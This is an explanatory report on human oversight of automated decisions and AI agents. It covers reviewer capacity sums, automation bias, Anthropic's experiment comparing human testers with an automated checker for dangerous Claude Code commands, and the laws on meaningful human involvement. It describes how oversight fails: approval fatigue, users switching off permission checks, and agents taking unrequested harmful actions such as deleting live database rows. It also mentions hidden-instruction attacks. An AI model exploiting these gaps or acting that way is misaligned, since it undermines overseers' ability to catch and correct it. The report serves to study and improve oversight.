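# Supervising automated decisions at scale: policy boundaries, stop conditions, reviewer information and defaults

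## What it means to supervise decisions that no one has time to check

An automated decision is a choice or action that software carries out without a person deciding that case. Examples include declining a card payment, calculating a benefit entitlement and refunding an online purchase. Organisations automate such decisions largely because software can make thousands of them in the time an employee needs for a handful, but that speed also makes them hard to supervise. Supervision means that people can still notice a wrong decision and then prevent it, reverse it or change the system that produced it.

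*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers programs that follow rules written in advance as well as AI systems that learn from data. A decision can also be effectively automated even when a person makes the final choice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool's rating. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is acting on its own and to supervise it accordingly.

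An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions in other systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Definitions vary, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but most include some independence in planning and acting over several steps. A simple refund program compares a claim's date with the returns policy and pays or declines, whereas a refund agent might read the customer's message, look up the parcel in the courier's system, judge whether a photograph shows damage, issue the payment and write the reply. Any of those actions can go wrong, and an early mistake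 can spoil the rest.

Escalation means sending a case to a person instead of letting the system settle it. The reviewer is the person who then approves, rejects or changes the case.

### Three points at which a person can act

A person can approve an action before it happens, monitor the system with the power to intervene, or review what it did afterwards. Practitioners often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop", but these terms barely explain what the person's involvement changes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two more clearly. With approval, the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. With monitoring, the process runs to its end by default, but the person can divert or stop it.

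The difference between requiring a reviewer's approval and allowing a veto shows when the reviewer does nothing. If a refund needs approval and the reviewer is at lunch, the customer waits, but if the refund goes out after an hour unless the reviewer objects, the customer is paid without a review. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these two arrangements, although an established scale of automation levels places them side by side, as levels five and six, as though the second only gave the machine a little more authority. A designer has good reason to agree with Baum and Laux, since the screen, the staff and the workload may look identical in both.

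The amount of work that needs approval can also vary. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, a person approves only significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. At the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or failures, for instance before a payment above a preset amount. At the loosest level, the agent asks for nothing while it works, and people may audit its actions later.

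Monitoring works only if there is time to intervene. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car that brakes by itself in an emergency acts too fast for the driver to correct it, so the most a person can do is adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. A supervisor also has no time to stop a refund that leaves the shop's account within a second, but the shop can create that time by holding payments for a few hours. Review happens before the event if a person can step in before the decision takes effect, however long the wait, so this includes a batch of refunds held overnight until someone has looked through it.

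Review afterwards consists of audits and periodic reading of logs. A shop can then correct its rules, retrain a model or ask a customer to return money, but it cannot prevent the payment that prompted the review. Some systems ask for a person's view only after an agent has acted. If the action was irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

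Each point of intervention has a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and when volume is heavy, reviewers start to approve decisions without properly checking them. People who monitor decisions become less attentive over time, and people who look only at overall performance learn late about harm to individuals. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. An organisation can calculate how many decisions its reviewers have time to approve.

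### Ten thousand refunds a day

An invented online shop uses a system that decides 10,000 refund claims a day. The system gets 100 of those decisions wrong, either paying a claim it should have refused or refusing one it should have paid. The numbers are illustrative and easy to calculate with.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions a day | 100 (1%) |
| One careful review | 3 minutes, $3 |
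| One reviewer | 20 reviews an hour for 6 hours, or 120 a day |
| Checking every decision | 500 hours of review, about 83 reviewers, $30,000 a day |
| A team of five | 600 reviews, 6% of decisions, $1,800 a day |

The number of reviewers follows from the volume, the time each review takes and the hours a reviewer can work:

reviewers needed = (decisions a day × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × review hours per reviewer)

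For the shop this is (10,000 × 3) ÷ (60 × 6), or 83.3. The figure leaves out holidays, sickness and the managers a department of that size would need.

A large company could hire 83 people to check every decision. Whether it should depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. Checking everything would cost $30,000 a day, so even if reviewers caught all 100 wrong decisions, each would cost $300 to find. That is too much for a shop refunding $40 purchases, but it might be worth paying for an office that decides whether to stop someone's disability payments. If the system improved and made only 10 wrong decisions a day, customers would be better off, but each wrong decision would cost $3,000 to find by checking everything.

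If five reviewers work six hours each and look at every claim, they have 108,000 seconds between them, or 10.8 seconds a claim. That may be enough to confirm that a claim has a photograph attached, but not to judge whether the damage it shows was caused by the post or by the customer's dog. The EDPS similarly distinguishes checking that a picture shows a person driving from judging whether the driver is committing an offence, which takes longer.

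Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. But according to the EDPS, policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

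So the shop's five reviewers should examine 600 claims properly and leave the other 9,400 unchecked. If they pick the 600 at random, they can expect to see about six of the day's 100 wrong decisions and miss the rest. Picking cases by risk can do better than chance, but the team can still check only 600 claims a day. Even a modest audit can exceed that capacity. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example. For the shop, that means 1,000 claims a day, which would take more than eight reviewers at three minutes per claim.

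### What happens inside the 600

Reviewers don't stop every wrong decision they see. The catch rate is the share of those wrong decisions that they do stop. If the team sees six wrong decisions and stops four, its catch rate is two thirds. Multiplying the catch rate by the share of wrong decisions that the shop reviews gives the share of all wrong decisions that it stops. Here that is 2/3 × 6%, or 4%. A manager who hears only the catch rate could easily think the shop is much safer than it is.

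A false alarm is a correct decision that the system stops or escalates. If a shop makes 100 wrong decisions a day and escalates 600 claims, at least 500 of those are false alarms, even if its escalation rules catch every wrong decision. If it picked the 600 claims at random, about 594 would be false alarms. Each false alarm costs $3 in review time and delays a customer who did nothing wrong. Reviewers also end up spending nearly all day confirming that the system was right.

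That experience encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA notes that people are especially likely to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past, such as one that is right 99 times in 100. The EDPS observes from research on aviation that time pressure can make the bias worse. A reviewer with a queue to clear and a recommendation on the screen has a strong incentive to click approve. The click still counts as a review in the shop's figures, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that routine approval provides no oversight.

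### Why agents make the sums worse

The shop's arithmetic counts each claim as one decision, but an agent that takes five actions on each claim would take 50,000 actions a day. Even if approving an action took only 30 seconds, the shop would need 69 reviewers, and each would be judging only part of a task.

The fragments are hard to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a supervisor must follow the agent's plan, the tools it selects, the information it passes to them and its past actions, all of which appear faster than a person can meaningfully review them. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the difficulty is easy to recognise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* raises the further risk that someone who approves every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds.

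*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that approving each action of an agent across a long task is "impossible by construction". IMDA makes the weaker claim that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. The weaker claim is more accurate because feasibility depends on the number of actions. If a firm's agent takes 100 actions a day, one person can approve them all. At 50,000 a day, most actions will run without anyone's approval, whether or not the firm has planned for it.

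### Four decisions to make in advance

The reviewers can't check every claim, so the shop has to decide some matters before the claims arrive. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance as a form of human control in their own right, one that may remain workable for agents when they act too fast and at too large a scale for other forms of control. Their argument is conceptual and not yet fully developed, but the shop has little alternative. Suppose a customer asks for a $180 refund for a coat that never arrived.

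At least 9,400 claims a day will go through without a reviewer, so someone must decide which ones may. The policy boundary is the written rules on which actions the system may take alone, which need approval and which it must never take. *The system may pay claims of up to $100 alone, and the coat claim is for more than that, so it goes to a reviewer.* A lower limit would catch more mistakes but lengthen the queue. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can suffer when approval requests become too frequent or too hurried.

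No one can foresee every problem when writing rules. A faulty update could make the system repeat one mistake on every claim, and a weekly audit might not catch it until 70,000 decisions later. The shop therefore needs stop conditions, which are measurable events that halt an action, a run or the whole system until it meets stated conditions for restarting. *If the shop has already paid a refund on the same order, the system halts the coat payment until someone has compared the two claims.* The shop has to choose these events carefully so that they distinguish bad behaviour from behaviour that is merely unusual, such as the normal surge in refunds after Christmas.

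A claim that does reach a person gets three minutes. If the reviewer spends two of them finding the courier's website, one remains for judgement, so the shop must decide what reviewer information to put on the screen. *For the coat, the reviewer sees the delivery record, the customer's message and any earlier claims alongside the system's recommendation.*

The last decision is the no-response default, which is what the system does with an escalated case when no reviewer answers in time. If the system escalates 700 claims a day to a team that can review 600, 1,000 customers are waiting after ten working days. *If nobody has answered within two days, the system keeps the $180 and sends the coat claim to a team leader.* The shop could pay the customer at that point instead, which would be kinder to someone whose coat really did go missing. But claims would then be approved unless a reviewer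 objected within two days, so a fraudulent claim could succeed whenever the team was too busy to check it.

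## What reviewers catch when almost every case is fine

The refund shop example assumed that reviewers stopped two thirds of the wrong decisions they saw, which is far too high for some kinds of review. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which people supervising Claude Code, an AI agent, stopped about one dangerous action in seven. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it used to ask by default for the programmer's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses the experiment to help argue for handing most of those approvals to an automated checker, a separate model that judges an action before it runs.

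### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

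The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The checker stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic counted 800 commands that the checker stopped after a tester had approved them, and six that testers stopped but the checker allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
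| Checker allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the checker stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the checker missed. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused about 16, or 13.6%. The commands the checker missed were probably harder for people too, so a reviewer who sees only what a checker has let through may catch less than 13.6%.

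The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval requests, most of them harmless. But fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic also does not report how many testers got past 50 requests, or whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If the testers who clicked fastest also saw the most requests, part of the drop comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

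If the shop's five reviewers did no better than the testers, they would stop fewer than one of the six wrong claims they see each day, at a cost of about $2,200 for each one stopped. A refund reviewer with three minutes and a delivery record ought to do better than a programmer clicking through prompts, but the shop would have to measure how much better.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to support a change to it, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the experiment. Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but noted that the checker still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about attackers who hide instructions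 in material an agent reads.

The setting may matter more than the sponsor. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing by wiping a folder in a test environment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests from coding agents. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers with a live customer database might refuse more than the testers did. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is a poor estimate for any other workplace, but people would have to do more than six times as well to match the checker.

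Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side of this experiment. The rate matters because a tester who refused every request would have caught every dangerous command but finished no work. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the checker's false-alarm rate at 0.4% of harmless actions in employees' everyday use.

The experiment measured people approving requests in the ordinary course of a job. Anthropic does not claim that its checker beats careful review. It calls the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

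### What an approval rate can prove

A high approval rate alone cannot establish that reviewers click by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many Claude Code users do. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% in the earlier post. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who reads nothing and approves everything approves 100%. An auditor would struggle to tell the two apart from those rates. To find out who is paying attention, the auditor needs cases with a known right answer, like the planted command in the experiment.

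Users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan, and reject 39% of them. Anthropic treats the contrast as evidence that people look harder at plans, but people also have more to disagree with in a plan. A user can reject a safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, while she is unlikely to have an opinion about a command that lists the files in a folder. The 39% therefore shows that users of the same product readily say no when they have a view, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

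Users' settings are firmer evidence that they find the requests a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The reviewer's catch rate is irrelevant in those sessions because the reviewer receives no requests.

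Practitioners describe their own reviewing more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that close reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The respondents were volunteers, many probably interested in the subject, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. Three quarters also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers intended to do the same, most of them failed to do so when a dangerous request appeared.

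### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker.

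Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Anthropic advises developers to approve high-stakes changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have contained riskier work. People who choose manual approval may also differ in experience or in the kind of software they write.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when both did equal harm. Suppose manual approval and the checker each handle 10,000 sessions, and six in each group contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 checker sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6% and 2.4%. These numbers are invented, and the real flagging may not have differed between modes. But Anthropic does not publish the sample sizes, and a model did the grading. The result is consistent with the checker being safer, though it is much weaker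 evidence of that than the experiment with the testers.

### Why people miss what they are there to find

Rarity makes errors harder to catch. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Reading a command differs from searching a picture, and Anthropic showed every tester exactly one dangerous command, so its experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from other factors. Still, a tester who has approved forty harmless requests has learned to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

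The effect is awkward for anyone improving an automated system, because reviewers who meet fewer errors get less practice at spotting those that remain. At 100 wrong decisions a day, each of the shop's five reviewers meets about one wrong claim a day in a random sample. If the shop cuts its errors to ten a day, each reviewer meets one roughly every eight working days.

Automation bias adds to the problem in two ways. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a shop employee skips a claim that carries no fraud warning. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the employee approves a recommended refund for a coat that the courier's record shows was delivered and signed for. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a 2010 research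 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey as showing that the bias survives both training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Training can reduce some of the bias, but reminding reviewers to be vigilant after they miss errors will probably help little.

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that even attentive reviewers can miss an algorithm's mistakes. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

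### Overriding the machine in the wrong cases

Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight. Part of his evidence is the familiar problem of over-reliance. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

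Judges in several American jurisdictions erred in the other direction. They often departed from the scores meant to inform bail decisions, mostly to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An auditor who counted overrides would have found plenty of independent judgement, but on the evidence Green cites, the overrides generally did not improve the decisions.

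Green also objects that a formal reviewer can make a bad system look safe and then take the blame for it. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators and said the technology had not failed. But the chief and the vendors had far more say than the investigators over whether the police used the tool. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works.

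Green's argument is a strong reason not to assume that oversight works, but a weaker case against review in general, and he leaves open how much review could improve with better design. Much of his evidence also concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which reviewers cannot check when they make the decision. They can more easily check a past event, such as whether a parcel arrived.

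In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight of a biased system. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well a chosen job applicant had done at adding numbers or how much a chosen borrower had paid back. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a generic model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

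Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who decided without a model favoured women, those using the fair model showed no gender preference, and those using the generic model favoured men. EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's own summary, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The model reversed the direction of the professionals' bias, although it had only a weak influence on their choices. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. Most would have earned more by following the model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

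Hiring people to add numbers for five minutes is an artificial task, but it shows a limit of case-by-case review that would also apply in a real office. When a recruiter compares one man with one woman, the man may well be the better candidate. The discrimination appears only in statistics across hundreds of choices, so a recruiter looking at two applications cannot detect it. The professionals also could not look further into the applicants. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for feedback on whether decisions had been right and for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

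### Screeners who caught the errors

Screeners on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displayed a risk score from 1 to 20. For calls in the highest-risk group, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault had given the tool zeros in place of real information about the families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

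Screeners sent investigators 66% of all the calls that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They declined the other 43% of the mistakenly marked calls, even though each refusal required a supervisor's consent. But screeners also declined many correctly marked calls, so the 43% is not quite a catch rate. The gap between 66% and 57% is a more cautious guide to how well they told mistaken marks from correct ones.

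Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Later outcomes support their judgement. The county accepted more than half of the investigated calls with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

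The study is based on past records, and most of the scoring errors were small. The recalculated score is also only a better-informed prediction about a child. But the trained staff in this study were making real decisions, unlike Anthropic's testers and the professionals in the European experiment. Green acknowledges the result as an exception to the general pattern.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason. The screeners had heard or read the details of the call, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct data when the tool did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers raise the open question of whether screeners who joined later would have relied more on the score.

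### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent, and experienced programmers seem to move away from it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code use, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

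Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and intervening rather than approving every step. That is plausible, and it would be a sensible use of their time. But a user who approves each step can refuse one when asked and seldom needs to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions by experienced users replace refusals. The Decoder was more skeptical about the same figures in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

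In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These reasons suggest that people were following the work, but the study does not establish how many dangerous actions they stopped, or whether they stopped them in time.

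### Conditions for useful review

None of these researchers varied the conditions of review one at a time, so a designer has to infer which ones matter by comparing very different jobs. The evidence best supports giving reviewers independent information. The Allegheny screeners could check the score against a phone call and a set of records, whereas the professionals in the European experiment saw little beyond the facts the model had already graded. For the missing coat, the reviewer should be able to open the courier's own delivery record, because a summary written by the refund system could repeat the mistake the reviewer is there to find.

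Reviewers probably also catch more errors when saying no is an ordinary part of the job. The screeners sent only about 45% of calls for investigation, and Claude Code users turn down 39% of plans but 3% of permission requests. The shop can bring its reviewers closer to the screeners' situation by sending them doubtful claims. If 60 of the day's 600 escalated claims were wrong, each reviewer would see about twelve wrong claims a day instead of one, and would get more practice at catching them.

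Reviewers need to be able to decide a case without the system, which is a reason to have them settle some claims before they see its recommendation. They also need to know what counts as a mistake and to hear later whether they were right. A reviewer can check a rule like "refuse if the courier has a signature from this address", but if told to "use your judgement", each of the five has to invent a policy. If the shop suspects that its system refuses more claims from poorer districts, it should compare refusal rates across districts, because a reviewer can't see that pattern in a single claim.

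## Where the law requires a person to decide

Several laws restrict fully automated decisions with serious consequences for people, such as rejecting a job applicant. An employer therefore has less freedom than an online shop, which can largely decide for itself how many refund claims its staff check. The laws also set conditions for what counts as human involvement, and just clicking "approve" beneath a score usually doesn't meet them.

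As of December 2026, the data protection laws of the EU and the UK are in force. California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and its law on automated firing on 1 July 2027. The human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act take effect on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

### Which decisions are serious enough

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

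The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision with the person's express consent, when a contract makes it necessary, or when EU or national law authorises it. The organisation must then protect the person in other ways, for example by letting them ask for human intervention.

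The UK also covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, California's privacy rules instead list the decisions they cover, which are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. A $40 refund is not on that list. Whether the refund is covered in Europe is less certain, because a small refund hardly changes anyone's life but the customer may have a legal right to the money. The shop should get legal advice on this before it automates refusals.

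### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The law firm Michalsons reports that it counts as one if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court rejected a narrower reading, under which SCHUFA only calculates the score and the bank makes the decision. That reading could have left a gap in the applicant's protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

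The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows. An organisation must therefore comply even if no applicant objects.

The court gave no percentage for "strongly", but Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes its observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A designer can measure the same thing by counting how many people with low scores the organisation accepts. If it accepts two in a hundred, the score may well be determining the decision. High agreement between reviewers and the score, like a high approval rate, is not conclusive, but the organisation would then need records showing what its reviewers looked at besides the score.

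The case concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. When a company scores its own applicants, the question is whether its reviewer contributes anything to the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

### The UK allows more automation, with safeguards

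British law contained the same Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under the amended UK version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest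 it and obtain human intervention.

Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation can use such data in a solely automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law requires or authorises the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. It also cannot fully automate a significant decision if it processes the data on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a set of purposes that Parliament approved in advance.

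The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about it. The most detailed account so far is a draft of 31 March 2026 from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that a reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designer finishes before any real case arrives. By the same reasoning, a carefully written policy boundary would not make the decisions under it human decisions.

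A reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final ICO guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow, so these details could change. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

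*Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review has two roles in British law. Review before a decision can determine whether the decision is solely automated. Review can also be a duty under data protection law, as when a person asks for human intervention. A company that offers an excellent appeal has fulfilled one of its duties, but its original decision is still automated.

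### California's two approaches

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed rules, in its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), that would have covered technology that produces a score a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. After heavy criticism, the agency narrowed the definition to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It also dropped a passage about evaluating the need for human involvement from businesses' required risk assessments, according to a draft of its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025).

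Under the final rules, a business avoids the definition if its reviewer meets three conditions (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business with such a reviewer can rely on a score quite heavily and still fall outside the rules, whereas in the EU the same reliance could make the score itself count as the decision. According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses without such a reviewer must comply from 1 January 2027. Their duties include giving notice and offering a way to opt out.

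California's new employment law also sets requirements according to how much an employer relies on an automated system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, having vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. A reviewer's negative finding therefore has more force than under the other laws, because a manager cannot overrule it and use the output anyway.

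However, the corroboration requirement has a weakness because the reviewer may check the output against the same data that produced it, instead of independent evidence such as work samples or witness interviews. If a faulty scanner recorded a warehouse worker as absent, the reviewer could check the score against the scanner's log and wrongly conclude that the worker was absent.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies" and expects litigation over the term. Employers have reason to be cautious about it because they bear the burden of proof once someone shows, in a case about the human-review duties, that they used an automated system. They must then prove either that they did not rely primarily on the system or that they complied with the review and notice requirements. Each violation carries a $500 penalty.

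### Supervising the system as a whole

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable these overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

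EU lawmakers have delayed these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay does not change Article 22, so an employer that uses a hiring tool in December 2026 still has to comply with the GDPR.

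Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), takes a more flexible approach. Its guidelines urge banks to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, and a separate framework covers how a bank authorises, records and escalates an agent's actions as it runs. This description comes from *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. He works for a technology vendor, and one agent's costs are weak evidence about others, but they show why a bank would want to use its reviewers selectively. He suggests that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls.

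### Six hundred rejections a day

Suppose a large employer's software scores job applicants and proposes 600 rejections a day. A recruiter sees only the score, with one button to approve the rejection and another to change it. If she spends six hours a day reviewing them all, she has 36 seconds for each applicant.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR and 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | All relevant data | Before the decision |
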